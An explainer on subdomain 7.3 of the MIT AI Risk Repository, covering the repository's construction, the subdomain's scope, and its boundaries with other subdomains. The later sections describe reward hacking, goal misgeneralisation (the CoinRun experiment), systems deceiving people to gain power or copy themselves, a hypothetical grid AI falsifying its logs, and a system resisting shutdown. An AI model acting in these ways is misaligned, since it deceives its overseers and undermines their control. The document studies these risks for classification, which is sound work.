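# Lack of capability or robustness: subdomain 7.3 of the MIT AI Risk Repository

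## How the MIT AI Risk Repository and its domain taxonomy were built

Subdomain 7.3 of the MIT AI Risk Repository, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers risks from AI systems failing to do their job reliably. Robustness here means a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs or surroundings change. The Repository is a free online database of AI risks, with two ways of classifying them. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it with colleagues at the University of Queensland and several other institutions.

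The repository's makers gathered published classifications of AI risk (the source frameworks), copied each category and subcategory into a spreadsheet as a separate entry, and then sorted the entries. The database therefore lists risks described in other documents, not accidents. The current edition has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. One of the two sorting systems, the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Domain 7, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", includes subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness".

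Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built the repository because people who write about AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem (*The AI risk repository*, 2026). Psychologists call these the jingle and jangle fallacies. An earlier edition of the paper (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2025) gives "privacy" and "existential risks" as terms whose meaning varies between frameworks. The frameworks also cover only 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 20, so anyone who used a typical one as a checklist would miss most of the subdomains. The team hoped a shared reference might clear up disagreements that come only from wording and make the real ones easier to argue about.

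### Finding the frameworks

The team registered its plan in April 2024 and searched Scopus (a large index of academic literature) and seven preprint servers on 4 April. It looked for records that contained a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search returned 17,288 records.

Two authors screened the records with ASReview, a program that learns from each accept-or-reject decision and moves the most promising remaining records up the queue. Before starting, they judged the same 23 articles separately and agreed on 21. They planned to stop once several conditions were met, including a run of 50 irrelevant records and the appearance of four papers they already knew to be important. Three of the four appeared, but the program had ranked the last one several thousand places further down, which the team attributed to a bug.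 They switched to a different learning model, and the missing paper appeared within its first two records.

The team screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and included 43. More than half of the search results were never read by a human, which is normal for this technique but makes the review depend on how well the results were ranked. To find documents the search had missed, the team checked which works the included documents cited and which works cited them. They also asked the people who wrote them, along with other experts, what was missing. Of the 43 documents, 21 came from the keyword search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts.

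To be included, a document had to propose a structured classification of AI risks that spanned several sectors and locations. The team excluded works on one sector, one tool or one category of risk, and added the last of these exclusions after registering the plan. On a strict reading, a paper that classified only robustness failures, or only the errors of diagnostic software in hospitals, would not qualify. Subdomain 7.3 therefore reflects how broad surveys of AI risk describe failure, which may differ a good deal from how reliability specialists describe it.

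Five authors then copied out the name and description of each risk category and subcategory in the original wording, with the page number. This gave 777 entries. They did not merge duplicates, so three successive papers by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, each contribute their own entries.

### Best-fit framework synthesis, used twice

To sort the entries, Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, a review method of which Carroll, Booth and Cooper published a worked example in health research in 2011. It combines two older approaches. One codes data against a fixed scheme, "coding" meaning that a reviewer assigns each item to a category. The other has no scheme at the start and builds categories up from the data. The combined procedure goes like this:

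1. Pick the published framework that comes closest to the purpose.
2. Code a sample of entries with it.
3. Set aside the entries that fit nowhere and look for common themes among them.
4. Revise the framework by rewording categories, adding new ones or changing its structure.
5. Code more entries with the revised version, and repeat until it can take all the relevant ones.

This approach is fast because the reviewers start from an existing framework instead of inventing a structure. The authors acknowledge that the framework also influences how reviewers see the material. Material that the framework's creators did not consider may end up in categories that fit it poorly.

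The team had hoped to produce a single taxonomy but found that the source frameworks were of two kinds. Some classify risks by how, when or why they arise, with categories like "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others list particular hazards and harms, with categories like "Noisy Training Data". These specific entries did not fit into the broad causal categories, which were also too vague to be much use by themselves. So the team ran the synthesis twice, produced two taxonomies, and applied both to the same database.

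The Causal Taxonomy grew out of Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, a grid that crosses the timing of a danger with its cause. After three rounds of revision it had three variables:

- **Entity**: whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent**: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
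- **Timing**: whether it occurs before or after deployment.

Each variable also has an "Other" value for entries that are ambiguous or span both options. An entry about someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain would be classified as human, intentional and post-deployment. An entry about a car's vision system misreading a snow-covered road sign would presumably be classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

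### Where domain 7 came from

For the Domain Taxonomy the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. It was among the most cited works in the review, it was comparatively comprehensive, and its authors had already refined it over several papers. It has six risk areas:

1. Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion, such as text that repeats social stereotypes
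2. Information hazards, where a model leaks private facts or correctly infers them
3. Misinformation harms, from false or poor text that the user did not ask for in bad faith
4. Malicious uses, such as fraud, disinformation and surveillance
5. Harms from the way people interact with the model, such as trusting it too much because it seems human
6. Environmental and socioeconomic harms, from the cost of running the models to worse jobs

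The first six of the Repository's seven domains descend recognisably from this list, but the seventh does not. The 2022 taxonomy covered some performance failures, but only in the forms they take in language models. It placed false or poor-quality text under misinformation, and weaker performance for some languages and social groups under discrimination. It had no general category for AI systems that do not work well enough.

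Alexander Saeri coded a first batch of 100 entries and reviewed the results with Peter Slattery. The entries that did not fit the existing categories most often concerned system safety, failures and limitations, or vulnerabilities that threaten a system's performance or integrity. Saeri and Slattery therefore added a category, "AI system capability & safety". Its second subcategory, "AI failure from lack of capability or robustness", later became subdomain 7.3. The other subcategories covered AI pursuing its own goals, lack of transparency, AI sentience and rights, and lethal autonomous weapons. Other entries that had not fit went to different domains, with security vulnerabilities joining privacy in domain 2 and competitive pressure and governance failure going to domain 6.

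In the second round, Saeri coded another 100 entries and rechecked the first batch. Many source frameworks dealt with AI in general, so the team reworded labels written for language models answering prompts. They also gave the domain its present name, moved weapons to the domain on malicious actors, and renamed what is now subdomain 7.3 "Lack of capability or robustness". The old label described a failure and its cause, while the new one describes only a deficiency in the system.

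Saeri then coded the remaining 577 entries and showed the result to all the co-authors. In this third round, the team decided that the subcategory on AI pursuing its own goals mixed up what a system does with what it is able to do. They split it, so "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" became the new 7.2 and lack of capability moved down to 7.3.

According to the record, the short definitions were written in this third round, when Saeri had already been through all 777 entries. Jess Graham, another of the authors, wrote the longer descriptions from the entries in each subdomain. The coders had published descriptions to compare entries against in the areas inherited from Weidinger and colleagues, but they had no such text to start from for domain 7. The description of 7.3 is therefore largely a summary of the entries already placed there, and not every early entry had to meet it.

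### The coding rules

Three authors shared the coding, with one reviewer handling each entry and taking doubtful cases to the team. Reviewers coded what the source framework says, without guessing what its authors meant. Slattery and colleagues take this rule from grounded theory, a tradition in qualitative research that tries to draw concepts from the data instead of imposing them. They also offer the rule as a partial remedy for the lens problem.

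The rule keeps the coder's opinions out, but it leaves the coding vague when the source is vague. If a framework describes a failure without explaining it, the coder does not supply the explanation. The team's instructions use the statement "AI becomes dangerous" as the example of an entry with no clear cause or intent. About three in ten entries have no definite value for intent.

The team placed each entry it coded by domain in the single most relevant subdomain, but it acknowledges that the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, its example, could belong under misinformation or malicious use. Counts of entries per subdomain therefore treat the categories as exclusive when the definitions do not, and an entry that is half about robustness adds either one or nothing to the total for 7.3. The team coded 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) against the Domain Taxonomy, and the rest have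 no subdomain.

The authors acknowledge that having two people extract and code each entry independently would have reduced the risk of bias and error. They also haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. Later additions received no more checking, and perhaps less. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), an announcement from the project that maintains the database, from Version 2 onwards a single author extracts and codes the entries and brings only unclear cases to the core team. If the project has kept to that, more than half of today's entries were added this way.

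### Growth since August 2024

The Repository has had four releases.

| Release | Entries | Source documents | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, August 2024 | 777 | 43 | 23 |
| Version 2, December 2024 | over 1,000 | 56 | 23 |
| Version 3, spring 2025 | 1,612 | 65 | 24 |
| Version 4, December 2025 | 1,725 | 74 | 24 |

The paper that describes Version 4 appeared in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. The repository's totals are a more reliable measure of its growth than the increments in the project's announcements. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports roughly 200 new risk categories in Version 4, but the totals for Versions 3 and 4 differ by 113.

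All 31 documents added since the first release came from recommendations, as did 9 of the original 43, so the later part of the database depends on which documents people noticed and recommended. The team did not describe repeating the 2024 search. It screens suggestions from experts, framework authors and a public form on the website. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 recommendations and accepted 22; by December 2025 it had received another 78 and accepted 9. Several of those nine are narrower than the original criteria might suggest, including one on public chatbots, one on robots and other embodied AI, and one on AI agents that carry out scientific research.

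The 24th subdomain, 7.6, covers multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. It dates from Version 3; the taxonomy still had 23 subdomains in the December 2024 announcement. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the 2025 update by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the multi-agent subdomain as new and reports the rise to 65 documents and 1,612 entries. The subdomain was probably added because of a 2025 framework by Hammond, which joined the repository in the same release and has entries only in 7.6.

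Adding subdomain 7.6 did not change the number or name of 7.3. The wording on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, matches the paper's, although the two sources swap the numbers of subdomains 4.2 and 4.3. All five documents with entries in 7.6 joined the database in 2025, so either the first 56 documents had nothing that belonged there, or the team left older entries about interacting systems in their existing subdomains, which could include 7.3.

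## What subdomain 7.3 covers and which frameworks it draws on

The Repository gives subdomain 7.3 a short definition and a five-paragraph description. The short definition covers AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", and whose errors can have significant consequences, especially in critical applications and in areas that require moral reasoning. The description starts more broadly, with the failure of an AI system to fulfil its intended purpose.

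"Reliably or effectively" covers two faults. A translation program that gets one sentence in twenty badly wrong is unreliable, while one that is mediocre at every sentence is consistent but ineffective. Read literally, "under varying conditions" leaves out a program that fails in the same way whatever the conditions, because it never had the skill or because a programmer made a mistake. The long description includes those cases, so it is the better guide to what belongs in the category.

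Neither text sets a minimum for how bad the consequences must be. The areas listed after "especially" are where failure would hurt most, but the category isn't limited to them. The mention of moral reasoning reflects the literature, though it looks odd in a definition about reliability. Slattery and colleagues cite half of the 20 frameworks in the long description on moral questions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is less careful in its one-line summary of domain 7, which mentions systems that lack robustness but not systems that lack capability.

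The long description lists four situations in which a system may not perform as expected:

1. It lacks a skill that the task requires, or has only a weak version of it.
2. It meets data or conditions that its training did not prepare it for.
3. Noise, invalid data or an attacker disturbs its inputs.
4. Its developers made mistakes in the design or left out safeguards.

The database has no field for these situations, so matching an entry to one of them is a matter of reading the entry.

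### Missing or weak skills

For cases where a system simply lacks a skill, Slattery and colleagues cite Lambert Hogenhout's 2021 framework for ethical AI at the United Nations, Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind report by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024). The report's safety chapter separates capability failures, in which the system cannot do what someone asks of it, from goal-related failures, in which a highly capable system pursues the wrong goal. Goal-related failures mostly fall under subdomain 7.1.

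Gabriel and colleagues count some ethical shortcomings as capability failures. An assistant may be unable to represent an idea like "benefitting the user", perhaps because it treats all users alike and misses what a particular person needs. It may also be unable to work out whether an action will do more good than harm in a complicated world. Developers cannot easily train these abilities into a system, because training requires measures of benefit and harm, and good ones are hard to construct.

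Slattery and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system that decides the order in which patients receive treatment. It might be unable to take proper account of justice and beneficence (the duty to do patients good), so its rankings could be technically effective but immoral. If a hospital asked for the shortest average wait, for instance, the system could put quick cases first and people with complicated illnesses last. It would do very well by the hospital's measure, and would have failed only if its purpose included treating patients fairly. The long description presumably uses "intended purpose" in this broader sense, though it does not specify whose intention decides.

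Ideas of what is right also differ between cultures, between individuals and over time, a difficulty for which the long description cites a 2020 governance framework by Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm. People who test a system's moral reasoning, unlike those who test its arithmetic, may disagree about the right answer. This makes it hard to tell a system that lacks the skill from one that has it but applies values the tester does not share. The long description includes both cases in 7.3, since it covers moral reasoning that is absent, obsolete or out of line with human values.

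Several of the frameworks cited on this point are tests or catalogues of tests for language models, including two from Tsinghua University and one from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Such tests score models on moral judgement, which may be partly why it is classed as a capability here.

The entry "Harm caused by incompetent systems" is about worst-case performance, although its title suggests a clear case of missing skill. It comes from *Ten hard problems in artificial intelligence we must get right*, a 2024 paper by Leech and colleagues. PromptRiskDB, a separate website that republishes Repository entries with their codes, includes the passage on its page *Harm caused by incompetent systems*. The paper's first hard problem covers average and best-case performance. The second, which this entry describes, is how developers can ensure that a system will perform safely in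 the worst case, and how they can prove it.

A very skilled system can do badly by that standard. For example, a driving system might handle a million junctions correctly and then turn into oncoming traffic. Leech and colleagues argue that most advanced machine-learning models fall far below the reliability that engineers normally expect. They also warn that errors can cascade from one part of a system to another, and that a nominal human supervisor may be unable to stop them.

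The coder recorded the risk as caused by AI, unintentional and arising after deployment. This fairly describes the harms in the passage but leaves out the demand for proof. The long description deals with systems that fail, and it does not clearly cover a system that has worked so far but whose developers cannot show that it will keep working.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A machine-learning system learns patterns from its training data, and good results on similar data are only weak evidence of how it will perform on different data, which researchers call "out of distribution". The long description uses the term for any data or conditions that nobody anticipated during training. Its sources for this point include a survey of trustworthy language models by Liu and colleagues and *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* by Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022).

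Slattery and colleagues give two reasons why systems fail in this way. The system may never have learned the skill from its training data, or it may have learned it in a fragile form that does not carry over to messy real environments. For the second reason, they cite Gabriel and colleagues, and Steimers and Schneider. Steimers and Schneider's 2022 paper on the sources of AI risk was written at a German institute for occupational safety.

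Gabriel and colleagues use the same two reasons to explain why a system lacks a skill. They describe one kind of failure, a missing capability, which a change of conditions can cause. The Repository's long description splits this into two situations. Both belong in 7.3, so the split doesn't affect how failures are classified, but "missing skill" and "unfamiliar conditions" will often describe the same event.

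Their chapter also has a medical example that fits the long description less well. A medical assistant encounters a new disease and suggests an exploratory clinical trial that leaves participants in lasting ill health. This illustrates the problem of safe exploration. A system in a new situation may have to try things to learn, and some of what it tries will do damage.

A safe fallback action would help, but Gabriel and colleagues point out that no single fallback suits every case. A chatbot that can't handle a situation can often end the conversation, but that could be dangerous if the user is in psychological distress. The long description covers systems that perform badly when they meet something new, whereas the harm in the clinical trial comes from the system's attempt to learn how to perform well.

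### Disturbed inputs

Sometimes the situation is familiar but something has altered the input. The long description lists environmental noise, invalid inputs, and adversarial inputs, which attackers design to cause errors. For a model that learned to read X-rays from images of adults, a child's X-ray is out of distribution, while an adult's X-ray that is blurred because the patient moved is a disturbed input.

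The two situations overlap, because a badly blurred image is also unlike the training data. Slattery and colleagues cite three of the same frameworks for both. Other researchers do not separate them at all. Gabriel and colleagues summarise a 2022 list of unsolved safety problems by Hendrycks and colleagues in which "robustness" covers resilience to both attackers and out-of-distribution situations.

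The best-fitting entry comes from a 2022 survey of AI challenges by Saghiri and colleagues, and PromptRiskDB's *Robustness and Reliability* reproduces it. The survey defines robustness as the stability of a model's performance after abnormal changes in its input data. A malicious attacker, environmental noise or the crash of another component can cause these changes. For example, a broken camera may send blank frames to a car's software. Saghiri and colleagues were partly concerned with future systems with human-level intelligence, which they expected to be error-prone if they had the same weakness as today's models. The long description omits that concern and applies the point to AI systems in general.

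The coder marked this entry as unintentional rather than "Other", although an attacker presumably means to cause the failure. The coder seems to have considered only whether the AI system meant to fail.

A very similar entry, from the 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework* of China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), received a different code. The framework was added to the database after the first release. According to PromptRiskDB's *Risks from models and algorithms (Risks of robustness)*, AI systems are vulnerable to complex, changing environments and to malicious interference. TC260 says this is because deep neural networks are large and non-linear, so a small change in the input can produce a disproportionate change in the output.

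This entry combines unfamiliar conditions with deliberate disturbance, and the coder chose "Other" for its intent. Filtering 7.3 for unintentional risks therefore returns the attackers described by Saghiri and colleagues but leaves out the changing environments described by TC260. Two entries are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

### Design errors and missing safeguards

The long description's last situation covers oversights, undetected bugs and errors in the design process. It also covers the choice of algorithm, optimisation technique and model architecture, and the lack of technical safeguards against unintended uses. Much of this comes from Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, who keep these matters apart. They distinguish first-order risks from the second-order risks that these may lead to, and their first-order list includes:

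- **Algorithm**, which depends among other things on how well the model architecture and training procedure perform
- **Implementation**, which depends on the reliability of outside software libraries and on how developers review and test code
- **Misapplication**, which depends on whether developers can prevent, detect and stop misuse

Slattery and colleagues draw on Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter to list design errors separately from unfamiliar conditions and disturbed inputs, but place all three in subdomain 7.3. This is reasonable for a database that covers dozens of frameworks, but a developer would lose useful detail. For example, better code review can catch a bug in a library but will do little for a badly chosen architecture.

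The part about safeguards also draws on Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale risks. The long description cites it for two examples of the harm that can follow, lab leaks and addictive products. A system that leaks from a laboratory may work perfectly, and a product can be addictive because it does exactly what its designers built it to do. In both cases, the developers failed to foresee or control the effects. These examples extend the category beyond systems that do not work to include those that work but lack adequate protection.

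Schnitzer and colleagues give a more ordinary case in their 2024 framework for managing AI hazards, which was also added to the database after the first release. The entry, in PromptRiskDB's *Technical*, concerns the root causes of technical deficiencies and uses overfitting as its example. An overfitted model has adapted too closely to its training data, including accidental details. Developers can detect this by comparing the model's performance on the training data and on a separate validation set. A large gap suggests that the model has learned the examples rather than the general pattern. Developers can then apply regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage overfitting.

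The coder recorded this risk as caused by AI, unintentional and arising before deployment. Schnitzer and colleagues instead filed the passage under "Mode", which separates hazards by how people can assess and treat them. Technical hazards have numerical measures and remedies, some of which developers may be able to automate. The companion entry on procedural hazards, also on PromptRiskDB, covers problems that are hard to quantify and suggests that developers document the reasons for their choices.

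The coder gave the procedural entry a human cause and the technical entry an AI cause. That is debatable, since overfitting happens while people are training a model and often reflects their choices. It also shows up mainly when the model is given new data, so a design error made during development later appears as a failure under unfamiliar conditions.

The four situations therefore describe different aspects of failure and can overlap. "Design errors" describes where a fault came from, "unfamiliar conditions" and "disturbed inputs" describe what triggers it, and "missing skill" describes what the system cannot do. If a hospital's developers forget to include children in the training data, and the model then misreads a child's blurred X-ray, all four apply.

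### Broad headings and later additions

Some entries in 7.3 do not describe a single situation because they reproduce broad headings from the source frameworks. Nah and colleagues' 2023 article on generative AI, one of the original 43 documents, has a heading for challenges related to technology. The entry, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, lists training data quality, hallucination (a model's invention of false information), explainability, authenticity and prompt engineering. Some of these fit better elsewhere in the taxonomy, but as a group they are limitations of the technology, and 7.3 is the closest subdomain for such limitations.

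Florence G'sell's 2024 report on regulating generative AI contributed a similar heading, "Technical and operational risks". PromptRiskDB reproduces the text under it, which introduces a discussion of technical vulnerabilities, inaccurate output and opacity. G'sell attributes the harms to inherent limits of current technology that future advances may overcome. The report says the harms can result from normal or malicious use, but the coder marked the entry as unintentional.

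PromptRiskDB's entry *Damage to critical infrastructure*, from a 2024 paper by Gipiškis and colleagues on risk sources and risk management for general-purpose AI, fits the category even more loosely. According to the entry, AI in transport or power systems can cause substantial damage if it fails or malfunctions, and the growing number of connected devices makes infrastructure more vulnerable. Gipiškis and colleagues filed it under the physical impacts of AI. It describes the consequences of a failure but not the kind of failure, and a missing skill, a storm, a hacker or a bug could all cause the same blackout.

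The coder probably chose 7.3 because the Domain Taxonomy has no subdomain for accidental physical damage and the only cause in the passage is "failure or malfunction". The choice is defensible, since the short definition mentions critical applications, but it puts a consequence in the same list as overfitting, which is a cause. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter's two levels would have separated the two. Their table gives poor accuracy in estimating seasonal fishing quotas as an example of an environmental risk. The inaccuracy is a property of the system, and the environmental risk is a possible consequence.

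The long description does not reflect these additions. All 20 frameworks it cites come from the original 43 documents, and its text is essentially the same in the 2026 paper as in the first version. In Slattery and colleagues' supplementary tables, 24 of the original documents and 16 of the 31 later ones have entries in 7.3. These 16 include the documents on robots, public chatbots and AI systems that carry out research, as well as those by Leech, Schnitzer, Gipiškis and their colleagues.

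Many of the later entries would fit the existing description, as the one on overfitting does. The description would need new wording to cover the demand for proof of safety and the damage to infrastructure. Until that wording is added, someone deciding whether a risk belongs in 7.3 should look at the entries as well as the description.

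## Where 7.3 ends and other subdomains begin

Two other subdomains of Domain 7 are easy to confuse with 7.3. The first, 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers systems that act against ethical standards or what people want, especially what their designers and users want. Slattery and colleagues name two ways this can happen. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure that guides its training without doing what the measure was meant to reward. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Systems in 7.1 may also deceive or manipulate people to gain power or spread copies of themselves.

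Subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers abilities that increase a system's potential to cause mass harm. They include deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons development and situational awareness, such as knowing when someone is testing the system. Developers may build in these abilities, but a system may also develop them unpredictably during training or acquire them through tools or from a user.

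A system in 7.3 cannot do its task reliably, a system in 7.1 pursues the wrong goal, and a system in 7.2 can do something dangerous. Suppose a company uses AI to balance a power grid. If the system misjudges demand in a heatwave and causes a blackout, the failure belongs in 7.3. If it falsifies the log to keep its recorded outages low, that behavior belongs in 7.1. If it can break into the control systems of other grids, that capability belongs in 7.2, even if it never does.

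Improving a system can move it from 7.3 to 7.2, which covers dangerous capabilities. Slattery and colleagues list long-term planning that works in "novel or adversarial situations" among those capabilities. This is close to the robustness that systems in 7.3 lack, so a developer who makes a system more robust may also make it more dangerous.

### What the causal codes show

The Causal Taxonomy, which codes each entry's cause and intent, offers a rough check on this contrast. Slattery and colleagues give these shares for the current edition:

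| Share of entries | 7.1 Own goals | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 74% | 90% | 66% |
| Caused by humans | 8% | 7% | 18% |
| Intentional | 52% | 70% | 5% |
| Unintentional | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Caused by AI and intentional | 51% | 67% | 3% |
| Caused by AI and unintentional | 6% | 8% | 50% |

"Intentional" here means only that the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The system does not have to be conscious or malicious. The team adopted this wording after two coders found the earlier definitions too vague.

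The wording doesn't specify whose goal counts. One example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programs to deceive, where the goal is the programmer's. But if a system resists being switched off so that it can finish its task, its resistance is expected given its own goal and unexpected given its designers' goal. The high figure for 7.1 suggests that coders usually went by the system's goal.

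The figures for 7.2 are a little odd, since a system can have an ability without pursuing a goal. The source frameworks probably describe what a system would do with the ability, and the coders recorded that.

The codes fit the contrast well, but they are weak evidence for it. The same team assigned both sets of codes from the same passages, and would tend to code a passage about an AI system's goals as both "7.1" and "intentional". The match shows that the team was fairly consistent, but other people might still separate the subdomains differently. Also, a third of the entries in 7.1 have no definite value for intent.

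The profile of 7.3 has become less distinct since 2024, when 58% of its entries were coded as caused by AI and unintentional. The share coded as caused by humans has since risen from 9% to 18%. Newer frameworks may attribute unreliable systems to people more often, or later entries may have been coded differently. In 7.1, the share coded as caused by AI and intentional rose from 43% to 51%, while in 7.2 it stayed at 67%.

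### Goal misgeneralisation and the CoinRun experiment

Goal misgeneralisation is the hardest case to place. The Domain Taxonomy mentions it under 7.1, but it appears when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, and out-of-distribution failure is one of the four situations 7.3 covers.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) separated the two problems in an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a program that learns by trial and error, starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still made its way competently to the end of the level, but it scored badly because it missed the coin.

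During training, heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level had always earned the same reward, and heading for the end appears to have been easier to learn. The agent played the level well but pursued the wrong goal, so its failure belongs in 7.1. If it had lost its competence and fallen into lava or got stuck, the failure would belong in 7.3.

A score alone may not distinguish the two. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent did 3.63% better than the baseline, which could have meant that it had learned to seek the coin. But when the researchers looked at its behavior, they saw it run straight past the coin. The paper suggests that the agent scored higher because it had become better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

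A successful fix doesn't show which fault the system had either. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place. Agents with more varied training were less likely to ignore the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level. But more varied training data is also an obvious remedy for a system that lacks a skill in unfamiliar conditions.

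Varied training also requires developers to guess what will change. The follow-up paper describes another method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The ACE agent trained on the ordinary levels, then continued training on the altered ones without any information about rewards there, and learned to go for the coin.

Whether a goal is wrong depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues also describe an agent that runs through mazes and collects gems rather than lines. This is goal misgeneralisation if its designers wanted it to collect lines, but a success if they wanted gems.

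These researchers could move the coin and watch what the agent did, but a person coding the Repository has only a paragraph from a source framework. Two descriptions that could both fit the CoinRun agent may therefore be coded differently. If the paragraph warns that a system "may behave unpredictably in new environments", the fault could be either kind, and the coder would presumably put the entry in 7.3 because of the rule against guessing what authors meant. If it warns that the system "may pursue unintended objectives in new environments", the entry would go in 7.1.

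### Moral reasoning that differs from human values

Slattery and colleagues place both missing and divergent moral reasoning in 7.3. But a system that reasons competently from values most people reject is capable of moral reasoning, so its problem looks more like misalignment. The definition of 7.1 begins with systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or human values, which describes this case almost exactly.

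The hospital system that ranks patients efficiently but unjustly meets the definitions of both 7.1 and 7.3. The literature doesn't help in choosing between them, because Slattery and colleagues cite the same 2023 survey of AI alignment, by Ji and colleagues, for both. They cite it in the long description of 7.3 for the point about moral reasoning and under 7.1 for the technical obstacles to alignment.

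The CoinRun experiment suggests a way to divide such cases. If the hospital system would rank patients fairly when given a fairer measure, its goal was at fault. It would lack a skill if it had that measure and still could not work out who was worst off. On this reasoning, missing moral judgement belongs in 7.3, and divergent values would fit better in 7.1. The sources seldom give enough detail to apply this test, so a coder relying on the published descriptions could defend either choice.

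### Dangerous systems that fail

The definition of 7.2 lists three ways a dangerous capability can lead to mass harm: malicious people, misaligned AI systems, and "failure in the AI system". The third overlaps with 7.3. For example, a security firm might give an AI agent hacking skills to test a client's network. If the agent misreads an address and disables a hospital's network instead, its hacking skills fall under 7.2 and its mistake under 7.3.

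The long description of 7.2 covers how people might direct such capabilities and how a misaligned system might use them, but it barely covers the third route, accidents. These may be among the 8% of entries in 7.2 coded as unintentional and caused by AI. The same code would also fit an ability that emerged unexpectedly during training, so the figure is at best an upper limit on the AI-caused accidents that coders recorded there as unintentional.

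A small error rate that may be tolerable in an ordinary chatbot may not be tolerable in a system that can disable a network. Neither subdomain alone describes this combination of errors and dangerous capabilities, so someone assessing the hacking agent would need the entries on dangerous capabilities to see how bad an accident could be and those on robustness to see how it might start.

### Attacks, false information and weapons

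Outside domain 7, the subdomain closest to 7.3 is 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". It covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit, including ways of manipulating a system into unsafe behaviour. The two overlap because the long description of 7.3 includes adversarial inputs, which can manipulate a system in this way. For example, a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign is an attack that exploits the car's lack of robustness.

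The causal codes suggest that coders put such cases in 2.2 when the entry is about what attackers do and in 7.3 when it is about how easily a system goes wrong. In 2.2, 69% of entries are coded as human-caused and intentional, compared with 1% in 7.3. The robustness entries from Saghiri and colleagues and from China's TC260 fit this pattern, since both mention malicious interference but mainly describe unstable systems. A full search for entries on adversarial attacks therefore needs to cover both subdomains.

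Subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", differs from 7.3 in its consequences, because it is about people who come to believe something false and may act on it. The causal codes do not help to distinguish the two, since 55% of entries in 3.1 are caused by AI and unintentional, close to the 50% in 7.3. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it, the case belongs in 3.1, but 7.3 fits better if a coding assistant invents a software function and the program crashes.

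Hallucination would normally come under 3.1, but the broad entry from Nah and colleagues that lists it is in 7.3, so a reader who looks only in 3.1 will miss that entry. The passage, on PromptRiskDB's *Technology concerns*, does not specify who might be misled. The coder recorded the risk as unintentional and caused by AI, with no definite timing.

Autonomous weapons are the only borderline case that Slattery and colleagues explicitly classify. They place these weapons in 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", because they attribute the risks in most cases to deliberate decisions by the people who control the weapons. They accept that a weapon may also cause unintended harm through lack of capability, lack of robustness or loss of control, and that the risk would then go beyond malicious use.

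The words "in most cases" mean that an entry about a malfunctioning weapon could go in 7.3. Only 1% of the entries in 4.2 describe unintentional risks caused by AI, so such malfunctions are rare there. Either the coders placed them elsewhere or the source frameworks seldom discuss them separately. Readers interested in weapons that hit the wrong target may therefore need to look beyond 4.2.

Some failures fall under other subdomains because of whom they affect. A speech recogniser that works badly for some accents is unreliable under varying conditions, but it belongs in 1.3, which covers unequal performance across groups. Other failures fall outside 7.3 because of what the user does. Under 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", Slattery and colleagues describe a person in a mental health crisis who turns to an AI system they have come to trust and receives destructive advice. The system has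 failed at the task, but Slattery and colleagues emphasise the misplaced trust.

### Faults, harms and the missing reliability test

Many of these overlaps arise because Slattery and colleagues, as they acknowledge, do not separate intermediate faults, such as a poorly trained system, from final harms. One accident can therefore fall under several subdomains. For example, competition between companies (6.4) could lead one of them to release a medical chatbot too early. If the chatbot is unreliable (7.3) and gives a patient a false answer (3.1), the patient could trust it too much (5.1) and be hurt.

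Each subdomain describes part of that story, but an entry can have only one subdomain, so its classification depends on which part the source framework emphasises. The Repository also does not record interactions between risks, as Slattery and colleagues point out, so nothing in the database links the early release to the injury. This omission is a bigger problem for 7.3 than for a subdomain such as environmental harm, because unreliability usually matters for its consequences.

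Nobody knows how often two people would disagree about these cases. Slattery and colleagues recommend a formal study with coders from outside their team but have not run one. The agreement rates they report cover only which documents to include, so they do not show how often people would agree on whether a paragraph belongs in 7.1 or 7.3.

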